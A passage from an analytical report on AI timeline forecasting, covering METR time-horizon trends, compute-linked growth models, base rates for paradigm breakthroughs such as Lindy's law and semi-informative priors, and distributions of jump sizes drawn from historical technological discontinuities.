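But the early date could result from fitting a single line with a bend, which cannot include a jump. If progress did jump in September 2024 and then continue at a steeper slope, the best-fitting bent line would start rising more steeply before September to make up for it. Epoch AI's two separate lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. A jump in September would therefore produce a bend in roughly the spring. The older models on the faster trend are harder to explain this way.

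For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best overall fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Several curves that accelerate continuously did almost as well on individual measures. All three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The speed-up may therefore be less general than the other three measures suggest, although WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

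The METR slope also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR replaced part of its task suite in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds another distortion. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth up to early 2025 may come from models moving through this easier range. This can't explain later growth, because OpenAI's o3 had already reached an hour and a half by April 2025.

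Other errors affect the slope less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At 4 months per doubling, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by about 5 months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

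### What the steeper slope means for later dates

One reading is that reasoning models were a breakthrough that permanently raised the rate of progress. A forecaster who accepts this should discard the data from before 2024 and extrapolate the trend since then. The AI Futures Project moved in this direction in early 2026, when Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

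In December 2025 Kokotajlo had favoured a different explanation. Companies had started to use much more compute for reinforcement learning in 2024. Because they started from a small base, they could increase it very quickly at first, but not after it became most of their training compute. On this view, the slope should fall back towards its long-run average. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. *METR Time Horizons* also expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

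The bend could also be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The argument for this is mostly conceptual. If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the time horizon becomes infinite, which exponential growth can never reach. Kokotajlo considered it plausible but unlikely that the 2024 bend was the first sign of this. Other benchmarks also sped up, and the argument about infinite horizons gives no reason to expect that.

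*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* objects to putting much weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. In reply, a forecaster who had used such a curve largely agreed about the data and said the conceptual argument was the main reason for including the curve. In March 2025, METR itself found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date.

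The choice of curve matters more as the threshold gets higher. If every doubling takes T months, n doublings take n × T. If each doubling takes a fraction d less time than the one before, they take

T × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) / d

If the first doubling takes T = 3.6 months and each later one takes an illustrative d = 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from a working week to a working year (5.6 doublings) in 16 months, compared with 20 at a constant doubling time. The doubling times add up to T/d, or 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite three years from the start. At a constant doubling time, it would have doubled ten times by then, to about 20 working years.

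Kokotajlo's preferred superexponential curve put the Automated Coder in 2029. When he replaced it with an exponential and kept everything else the same, the date moved to 2034. An exponential with the faster doubling time of about 4 months gave 2030, one year later than his original forecast. He doubted that the other settings should stay fixed, though, because a different trend might also change which horizon an Automated Coder needs.

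A commenter on tdo's post noted that the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the same group, implied an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August, more than three doublings short. The AI Futures Project later attributed about 0.6 years of the delay in its revised forecast to slower growth in the 80% horizon.

An exponential trend has a constant slope, and a superexponential one makes each doubling a little quicker than the last on a fixed schedule. Kokotajlo's idea was to give new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope, though he gave no percentage or resulting date. The line would then stay straight until a breakthrough happened, and the trend up to that point would not indicate when to expect it.

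The 2024 shift is a single case, so forecasters can't use it to estimate precisely the rate of breakthroughs or the distribution of new slopes, and they have to look at a longer history of research for the rate. The shift does suggest that a model should allow a jump and a change of slope to occur together, since both seem to have happened at once. The model should also allow a steeper slope to be temporary, as Kokotajlo expected it to be after the growth in reinforcement learning.

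### Tying the slope to compute

Whitfill and colleagues ask what would happen to the trend if compute stopped growing so quickly. They use the same kind of research law as the takeoff models, but with compute for experiments as the only input. In that law, algorithmic efficiency soon settles at a growth rate of λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. As long as compute for experiments and for training grow together,

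growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

They put γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. If compute grows 3.9× a year (0.59 OOM), the horizon grows by 0.454 × 1.95 × 0.59 = 0.52 OOM, or 3.3× a year, which matches the 7-month doubling. If compute growth halves to 0.295 OOM a year, the horizon doubles about every 14 months. If the law also includes human researchers, halving compute growth slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

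The calculation requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. Within each family, log horizon rose roughly linearly with log compute over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, so they do not consider the evidence decisive.

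The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is 7 years, because more of the wait falls in the slow period. If γ declines with scale, as the flattening suggests, the delay for even a one-week horizon rises from 2 years to 7.

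Whitfill and colleagues' model does not represent a breakthrough separately. It assumes that all algorithmic progress depends on compute, so when compute growth slows, new methods also arrive more slowly. An architecture that a small team found using little compute would break this link. It could raise algorithmic efficiency without extra compute, or raise γ, so that the same compute growth lengthened the horizon faster. The model also rules out an acceleration driven by AI research labour alone, as they acknowledge.

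The 2024 change of slope is already hard to reconcile with the proportional link, which assumes that the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues infer algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year from the older slope, with a 95% interval from roughly 2× to 37×. If γ is still 0.454, a horizon that grows 10× a year needs 2.2 OOMs of effective compute a year. With compute growing 3.9× a year, algorithms would have to supply the other 1.6 OOMs, an improvement of about 40× a year. Alternatively, algorithms may still be improving 3.5× a year while γ has risen to about 0.88. Faster algorithmic progress and a higher return to compute would produce the same line, so the time horizon alone can't show which occurred.

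### The record up to late 2026

By May 2026, METR's task suite was too easy, and its page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

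The update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizon could keep doubling while these abilities lag. Research depends on them, so a forecaster who extrapolates the trend to predict when research will be automated may choose a date that is too early.

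The predicted return to a slower pace had not appeared by November. It could still come in 2027, and AI's contribution to research may be hiding it. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also too close to the earlier figure of about 4 months to show that the doubling time is shrinking.

The ECI has been even steadier. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and all of them scored within about 2.2 points (eight weeks of progress) of Epoch AI's straight line. No model in the data had beaten the June record by mid-August, so the best score was about two months behind the line at the end of August. Gaps of this length are normal between releases.

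A jump in one ability can disappear in such an average. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released in June, was only half a point above the ECI line, so the general index would have given little warning of the jump in hacking.

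Most forecasters still underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure was already $100 billion in July. Todd's own "continuation of trend" forecasts were also too low. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

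A miss that large can look like a jump in ability even when there wasn't one, because percentages exaggerate changes in the middle of the scale. When ability rises at a constant rate, a score on questions of similar difficulty climbs slowly at first, then very quickly, and then slowly again near 100%. Todd also found that the four sources of progress he had named in March 2025 (pretraining, reinforcement learning, more compute while answering, and better software around the model) had all kept working, so he didn't need a fifth to explain the progress.

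Time-horizon forecasts went wrong in a similar way. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and the forecaster raised the estimate to allow for a possible speed-up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. If the time horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 46 hours after seven months, close to the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. Doubling every 7 months would give 24 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but steady growth on the newer slope is enough to explain the result.

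Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions with results on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 62% and models scored 82%.

These results suggest that faster steady progress was the main cause of the misses in 2025 and 2026, and that hacking was the clearest case of a jump. But the faster progress may itself have begun with a jump in 2024. If so, the most serious error was to keep using the old slope after it had changed. That error was easy to make because the evidence of a change was still limited. At the end of 2025, more than a year after the first reasoning models, Epoch AI's test favoured a bend in the ECI over a single straight line by only 5.7 to 1.

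## Estimates of how often breakthroughs come

A few forecasters have used the longer history of AI research, or of technology in general, to estimate how often breakthroughs come. Some count individual insights, some count the invention of AGI, and one counts paradigms as important as the transformer.

### Counting insights

In 2018 the Median Group published an interactive model that treats AI progress as an accumulation of insights, meaning advances in understanding that let a system do more without more compute or other resources. The group compiled a dated list of insights going back to Han dynasty China. It estimated the rate of new insights by fitting a straight line to the running total since 1945. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline models, this estimate uses discoveries that the group considered at least as significant as the LSTM.

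The user supplies the other input, which is the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found. If they have found N insights, that share is q, and k new ones arrive each year, then

wait = N × (1 − q) / (q × k)

Suppose researchers have found 100 insights and add one a year. If a user thinks these are 90% of the insights AGI needs, the estimated wait is 11 years. At 80% the wait is 25 years, and at 50% it is 100. The estimate depends mostly on this percentage, q, and a list of past insights contains almost no information about how many are still missing.

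Users who don't want to commit to one share can use a Pareto distribution, a fat-tailed distribution that allows the total to be many times the number found so far. The chance of having every necessary insight within t years is then

P(t) = 1 − (N / (N + kt))^α

where a smaller α makes a very long wait more likely. With the round numbers above and α = 1, the chance within 20 years is 17%. Epoch AI reports the model's own output as 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000.

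Epoch AI's staff weighted five models and gave this one 3% of the total, compared with 50% for Cotra's. The straight line is too optimistic if researchers found the easiest insights first, and too pessimistic if a larger field finds them faster. The model also counts every insight above the cut-off equally, so it doesn't estimate how often one as large as the transformer arrives.

### A chance of success per trial

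Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts from much less information. Researchers began working on AI in 1956 and had not built AGI by the end of 2020. He treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and each year without AGI lowers his estimate of that chance.

The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the chance of building it is 1/66 in the next year and 20% by 2036. Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule would have implied, when the field was founded, a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten.

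His more general rule is

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, and v is the number of virtual successes. The higher v is, the more slowly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the estimate starts at 1/100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1/200 if v is 1 but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson prefers v = 1 and finds that reasonable alternatives make little difference.

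The first-trial probability matters far more. Davidson estimates it from groups of comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 of these, which took a median of 75 years. He considers all these comparisons fairly weak evidence, and uses a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. When v is 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is m / (m + N + n − 1). For the 16 years to the end of 2036, this gives 16/379, or about 4%.

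The estimate rises when a trial is something other than a year. The central estimate is 8% if each 1% increase in the total AI research ever done counts as a trial, and 15% if each 1% increase in the compute of the largest system does. Both quantities were growing quickly, so many trials would fit into those 16 years. Davidson gave the three definitions equal weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance by 2036. Other plausible inputs gave results from 1% to 18%.

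Success in this model means AGI, however many breakthroughs that takes. Davidson also tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. These versions gave a much lower chance of success at first, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simple model's, because neither kind of model contains information about how many steps remain.

Both also leave out how capable current systems are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. As of late 2026, the omission probably makes them too low.

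In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) assign a separate probability of 60% to the invention of the necessary algorithms by 2043. They summarize their reasoning as "Hard to say", adding that nobody knows how to do it, but progress is promising and effort is accelerating. They don't derive the figure from a record of past discoveries. A constant chance of about 4.5% a year would give 60% over 20 years.

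The algorithmic breakthrough is one of ten steps in the forecast, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. The others include cheap robots, enough chips and no derailing war. The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Even if the algorithms were certain to arrive, the product would be only 0.7%, so the forecast hardly depends on the breakthrough.

### Nine years since the transformer

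In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who think that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He estimates when the next paradigm will arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. The transformer had been the newest paradigm of its size for nine years, so he expects the next one in about nine more.

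The law follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. Suppose T years have passed since the last one. If the next arrives within t years, the elapsed part makes up at least T/(T + t) of the whole gap. When every position in the gap is equally likely, the chance of that is

P(t) = t / (t + T)

Setting P to 50% gives t = T, so the median wait after nine years is nine more years. The table compares this formula with a constant rate of one breakthrough every T years. It also includes Alexander's other case, a paradigm as large as deep learning, with deep learning dated to 2010.

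| Chance that the breakthrough has arrived | Lindy, T = 9 | Constant rate, 1/9 a year | Lindy, T = 16 | Constant rate, 1/16 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 6.2 years | 16 years | 11.1 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 20.7 years | 144 years | 36.8 years |

Alexander argues that even someone certain that AGI needs another advance as large as the transformer should give that advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years. This argument relies on the near-term figures, which barely differ between the two columns. The long-term figures differ by a factor of about four, so a safety researcher who wants to know whether there might be decades to prepare would get opposite impressions from the two columns.

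They differ because the constant-rate column assumes that the rate is known. If the forecaster instead believes the rate is constant but unknown, and spreads that belief over an exponential distribution with an average of 1/T, then averaging over all possible rates gives exactly t / (t + T). Some of the weight falls on very low rates, which produce the very long waits. The forecaster should also lower the estimated rate with each year that passes without a breakthrough, because each such year is evidence that breakthroughs are rare. Under Lindy's law, the rate falls from 11% a year today to 5.6% after nine more years without one.

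Davidson's rule with one virtual success has the same form, and so does the insights model when α is 1. They differ only in the value of T. Lindy's law applied to AGI since 1956 would set T to 64 years, while Davidson's central estimate effectively sets it to 363, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to 299 more years of failure. Alexander adds no extra years. He is asking about a type of event that has already happened, so there is less reason to start with such a low estimate.

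Expressed as yearly chances, the estimates cover a wide range.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Insights model, 2030–2050 | All insights needed for AGI | 0.2% |
| Semi-informative priors, 2021–2036 | AGI | 0.5% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023–2043 | Algorithms for transformative AGI | 4.5% |
| Lindy, next year, T = 16 | Paradigm as large as deep learning | 6% |
| Lindy, next year, T = 9 | Paradigm as large as the transformer | 10% |

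Much of this fiftyfold range arises because the estimates are for different events. Those in the upper rows include everything AGI needs, while the one in the lowest row is a single advance of a size researchers have achieved before. The lower rows are more suitable for adding a breakthrough rate to a compute-based model, because the upper ones already estimate when AGI will arrive and would duplicate the rest of the model.

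### What one to six past events can establish

Alexander lists six landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with more than one layer of adjustable connections) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. He compares the list to an evolutionary tree and asks how far back a sceptic would place the common ancestor of AGI and today's language models. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Two prominent sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, think the field went wrong with language models. LeCun expects the solution to come from within deep learning, while Marcus expects deep learning to be combined with something else.

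T depends on which past advance counts as the last breakthrough of the relevant size. T and the median wait are both 2 years if reasoning models count, and 59 years if nothing since the multi-layer perceptron does. The formula doesn't determine which advance to use, and that choice affects the estimate more than the choice between Lindy's law and a constant rate.

Even with an agreed list of breakthroughs, there are very few data points. If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate and one has arrived in the 16 years since 2010, the standard 95% interval for that rate runs from one every 630 years to one every 3 years. Counting all six of Alexander's landmarks over 70 years narrows the interval to between one every 32 years and one every 5. But those six include both large and small advances, and one of them, 2024's reasoning models, was not a new architecture. Counting only events like the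 transformer makes the sample smaller and the interval wider again.

Hindsight distorts the list too. The gaps between its last five entries are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. This pattern could reflect a rapid acceleration, or it could equally mean that people writing in 2026 remember smaller advances if they are recent. The list could also omit an important discovery that researchers have not yet recognised. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, so an architecture as important as the transformer published in 2025 would probably be missing from every list. The time since the last breakthrough, on which Lindy's law depends, would then be shorter than the lists imply.

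### What could change the rate

None of these formulas accounts for the amount of research effort. Alexander expects advances to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas, but he argues that fields usually grow enough to compensate, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he treats the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait. That is plausible for the median, but it isn't a strict bound, because the next advance could be much harder than the last.

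Davidson's research-based trials are one way to combine the two effects. Each 1% increase in a field's total research counts as one trial, and every trial has the same chance of success. Each trial therefore takes more work than the last, and the yearly breakthrough rate depends on how fast the total grows, not on its size. A field whose total research grows 10% a year completes about 10 trials a year, and one growing 40% completes about 34.

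Automated research would be an extreme case. Suppose that a year's work currently adds 10% to the total, and that AI gives the whole field 900 times as much labour, the figure Davidson and Houlden use for a single company. The total would grow 91-fold in the first year, equivalent to about 450 trials, but would only double in the second, equivalent to about 70. Under this rule, automation makes a breakthrough far more likely at first, but the rate then drops quickly unless the workforce keeps expanding. The calculation counts only labour, so a shortage of compute for experiments would reduce the initial burst.

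How often breakthroughs come also depends on whether developers want a new paradigm. Alexander argues that new paradigms have been useful when an old one stopped turning scale into results, and that leading labs won't risk a replacement while language models still improve with scale. If progress stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while labs tried existing proposals, after which scaling would resume.

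If he is right, the breakthrough rate is low while current methods work and jumps when they fail. The two routes to AGI in Yudkowsky's disjunction would then depend on each other, contrary to the assumption behind the earlier formula. But the argument assumes that one of the existing proposals is good enough. If none is, researchers would have to start looking for a new one when progress stalls.

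The labs' reluctance may also be weaker than he suggests. One contributor to *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took the release of o1 as a sign that commitment to one paradigm does not stop leading labs from innovating when existing methods reach diminishing returns. The release is reasonable evidence about training methods but weaker evidence about architecture, since the labs could change how they trained models and keep most of what they had built.

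### AI systems as researchers

The evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is much stronger now than when most of these estimates appeared. METR's November finding about Anthropic is a large part of that evidence, and it helped change Dwarkesh Patel's mind. Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

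AI might speed up the many small refinements without speeding up the search for a new architecture, so faster progress does not necessarily mean more frequent breakthroughs. That search is easier to automate if a computer can score the results. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that it can. The error in predicting unseen text is easy to measure, and other tests, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, do not depend on any particular paradigm. General advances also tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images.

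A listener, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody has to define the metrics, and that defining ones an AI can't game is most of the work. The transformer's history partly supports Patel. Its advantage over the LSTM was already about eightfold in very small experiments, so an automated search that scored small networks could have found the transformer. The same search would reject a design that was worse than a transformer at small sizes but better at large ones. But in Patel and Han's experiment, the larger gains came from data, and Patel attributes those mainly to filtering and synthetic text. AI could take over that work and produce fast progress without any new architecture.

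Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Daniel Kokotajlo does in their November discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about a software-only singularity, in which the feedback that Davidson and Houlden model, with compute held constant, continues over many orders of magnitude. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years because he thinks the evidence does not justify more, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, much sooner than his earlier position on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AGI would take another three decades.

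Neither of them gives a breakthrough rate, but their disagreement about a software-only singularity affects estimates of that rate. Suppose, as before, that human researchers have a 5% yearly chance of a breakthrough, and that a software-only singularity would multiply that rate by eight from the start. The three-year chance of a breakthrough is then 14% without the singularity and 71% with it. If the singularity has a 15% chance of happening, the middle of Erdil's range, the combined chance of a breakthrough is 23%. If it has a 50% chance, the combined chance is 43%. People who agree about how often humans find a new paradigm can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two on the chance of one by the end of 2029, because they disagree about feedback in AI research. The two combined figures would be closer if the speed-up started later.

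### Odds that language models are enough

Some people have estimated the chance that AGI will need a new paradigm. In a 2025 exchange with Steven Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave about a 65% chance that language models will be the key paradigm behind AGI, or more precisely the full automation of AI research. He included language models further trained with reinforcement learning. He called the view not very well considered, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. For superintelligence, he guessed around 30%.

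The 65% is the chance that language models reach AGI given that AGI arrives before 2035, not their overall chance. That condition excludes many futures in which they fall short and AGI comes later. If the chance of AGI before 2035 were 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, language models would reach it by then in about 32% of all futures and something else would in about 18%. To account for that 18%, new paradigms sufficient for AGI would have to arrive at a rate of at least 2% a year over ten years.

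Greenblatt also estimated the chance of a sudden jump equal to at least two years of overall progress. He gave it 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20% at any point before AI becomes vastly superhuman. Lindy's law gives a higher figure, a 36% chance of a transformer-sized paradigm within five years. The estimates could both be right, because a new paradigm might not cause a sudden jump. Greenblatt expects early versions to be weak and developers to combine them with language models, which would spread the gain over time.

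Others are more doubtful about language models. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), put the chance that they become a transformative technology at about 20%. Byrnes, who thinks they won't scale to superintelligence, estimated that the next paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. All of these judgements predate the acceleration METR measured in 2026. The survey answer is also compatible with a new paradigm arriving next year or next century.

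People who follow the question closely find it hard to hold a stable view. The contributor who was reassured about the labs by o1 said their median estimate for superintelligence was decades away after talking to some colleagues and less than ten years away after talking to others.

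## Estimates of how large a breakthrough could be

A breakthrough every ten years would barely change a forecast if each brought a threefold gain but would transform it if each brought a millionfold gain. Neural-network research has one clear precedent, the transformer, and researchers disagree about how large a gain it brought. The estimates already described run from 7.2× to 352×, or 0.9 to 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate of 20–50× for training runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, somewhat below their own estimate of 77× for 2017 compute levels.

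### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in technologies from ships to superconductors. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the record came. If a measure had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in 5 years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

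They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, many of them in trends too noisy for the jump to mean much. Only 14 were both larger than a century and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one of these larger jumps, which on average accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. The group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these shares are at best upper bounds for technology in general.

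Ten events produced the 14 large jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes them in enough detail to convert seven into rough multipliers.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at the old rate | Multiplier | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Power per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | 2,250× | 3.4 |
| Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | 35× | 1.5 |
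| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 | 25× | 1.4 |
| SS Great Eastern | Ship size | about 400 | 5× | 0.7 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structure | over 1,000 | 5× | 0.7 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 | 4× | 0.6 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | 3× | 0.5 |

Most of these multipliers are small, but they count as centuries of progress because the earlier trends were so slow. The transformer's multiplier of 77×, or 1.9 OOMs, was larger than any of them except the one for nuclear weapons, yet it might not count as a jump by AI Impacts' measure. If algorithms were already improving 3× a year, 77× is only four years of progress. At the 1.24× a year that Patel and Han measured for model recipes since 2019, it is 20 years.

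AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in either of the AI trends it checked, image recognition around AlexNet and chess ratings from 1984 to 2018. This may be partly because it is hard to get ten years ahead of a fast trend. The image-recognition trend was also based on only two years of earlier competition results.

Architectures also differ from most of these technologies in that a new one has to beat its rivals on measures the whole field is trying to improve. By contrast, a wealthy patron or an ambitious engineer can build one enormous ship whether or not it is useful, and the Great Eastern lost money for years. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in product features such as ship size, but only 0.7 in other measures. Training efficiency is closer to the main purpose of the work than ship size is, so the overall counts probably overstate how often it jumps.

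The first non-stop transatlantic flight is a more useful comparison. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but none could set a record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then jumped, even though aeroplanes had improved gradually. A new architecture could likewise improve for years on small problems before it could compete with transformers on anything forecasters track.

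### Algorithms and ordinary innovation

Conventional computer algorithms resemble AI architectures more closely than bridges do. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. A family contains the known methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. The paper counted a new method as an improvement only if its number of steps grows more slowly than before as the problem gets larger.

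The average family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm. Nearly half the families made little or no progress, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In that fast group, the first algorithm usually needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the problem. A later algorithm avoided this, which can make it practical to solve large problems that were previously out of reach.

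The gain also tends to be larger on larger problems. Algorithms for finding a point's nearest neighbour in a dataset improved by a total of about 15× for 100 points and 4 million× for 100 million. The median algorithm family improved 6% a year on problems of size one thousand and 28% a year on problems of size one billion. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with scale, though far less steeply.

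The comparison is limited because Sherry and Thompson included only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer. A language model approximates, and its error falls gradually as compute grows, so machine learning may have nothing equivalent to the escape from exponential time. An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly can also be useless in practice. Some matrix-multiplication algorithms are excellent in theory but have so much fixed overhead that nobody has implemented them. Such cases were rare among the families that Sherry and Thompson could check. An architecture whose error falls faster with compute could have the same problem if its advantage began only at scales beyond any affordable training run.

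The economist Robin Hanson thinks innovation in AI is no lumpier than innovation elsewhere. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he sees most innovation as many small advances with an occasional bigger one, and he cites evidence that academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field. Once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field, they follow nearly the same lognormal distribution in most fields. If machine learning advanced in unusually large steps, Hanson would expect its citations to be unusually unequal. He also argues that a single impressive result, like a single large earthquake, should barely change anyone's estimate of the distribution of sizes, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

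But citations are a poor measure of size. They might reflect a paper's rank within its field, which Hanson considers but thinks unlikely, and then every field would have the same citation curve regardless of how large its best discovery was. Even if he is right, AI would be as lumpy as fields that have occasionally produced something like nuclear weapons.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the efficiency gains that leading developers find. Many are about 1.2× (0.08 OOMs), some are about 2× (0.3 OOMs), and "every once in a while" one is about 10× (1 OOM). Steven Byrnes, who wrote the article, suspects that some of these gains come from engineering work that only restores efficiency lost when a company moves to more or newer chips.

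### Three distributions of jump sizes

None of these comparisons provides a distribution that a forecaster can copy into a model, so the forecaster has to choose one. The choice matters most for jumps larger than any on record. Let M be the multiplier from a breakthrough and X = log₁₀ M its size in OOMs, and suppose only gains of at least 1 OOM count as breakthroughs.

If M is lognormal, X follows a bell curve, and very large values of X are extremely rare. If X is exponential, each additional OOM reduces the probability by the same factor:

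P(X > x) = e^(−(x − 1)/s)

Here s is the average number of OOMs above the minimum. If X follows a Pareto distribution, the probability falls by the same factor each time the number of OOMs doubles:

P(X > x) = (1/x)^k

A smaller k makes large jumps more likely. The table compares the three distributions, each set so that half of all breakthroughs exceed 2 OOMs, roughly the transformer's gain at 2017 compute. This requires s = 1.44 and k = 1. The lognormal is the upper half of a bell curve centred on 1 OOM.

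| Chance that a breakthrough exceeds | Lognormal multiplier | Exponential in OOMs | Pareto in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 OOMs | 18% | 25% | 33% |
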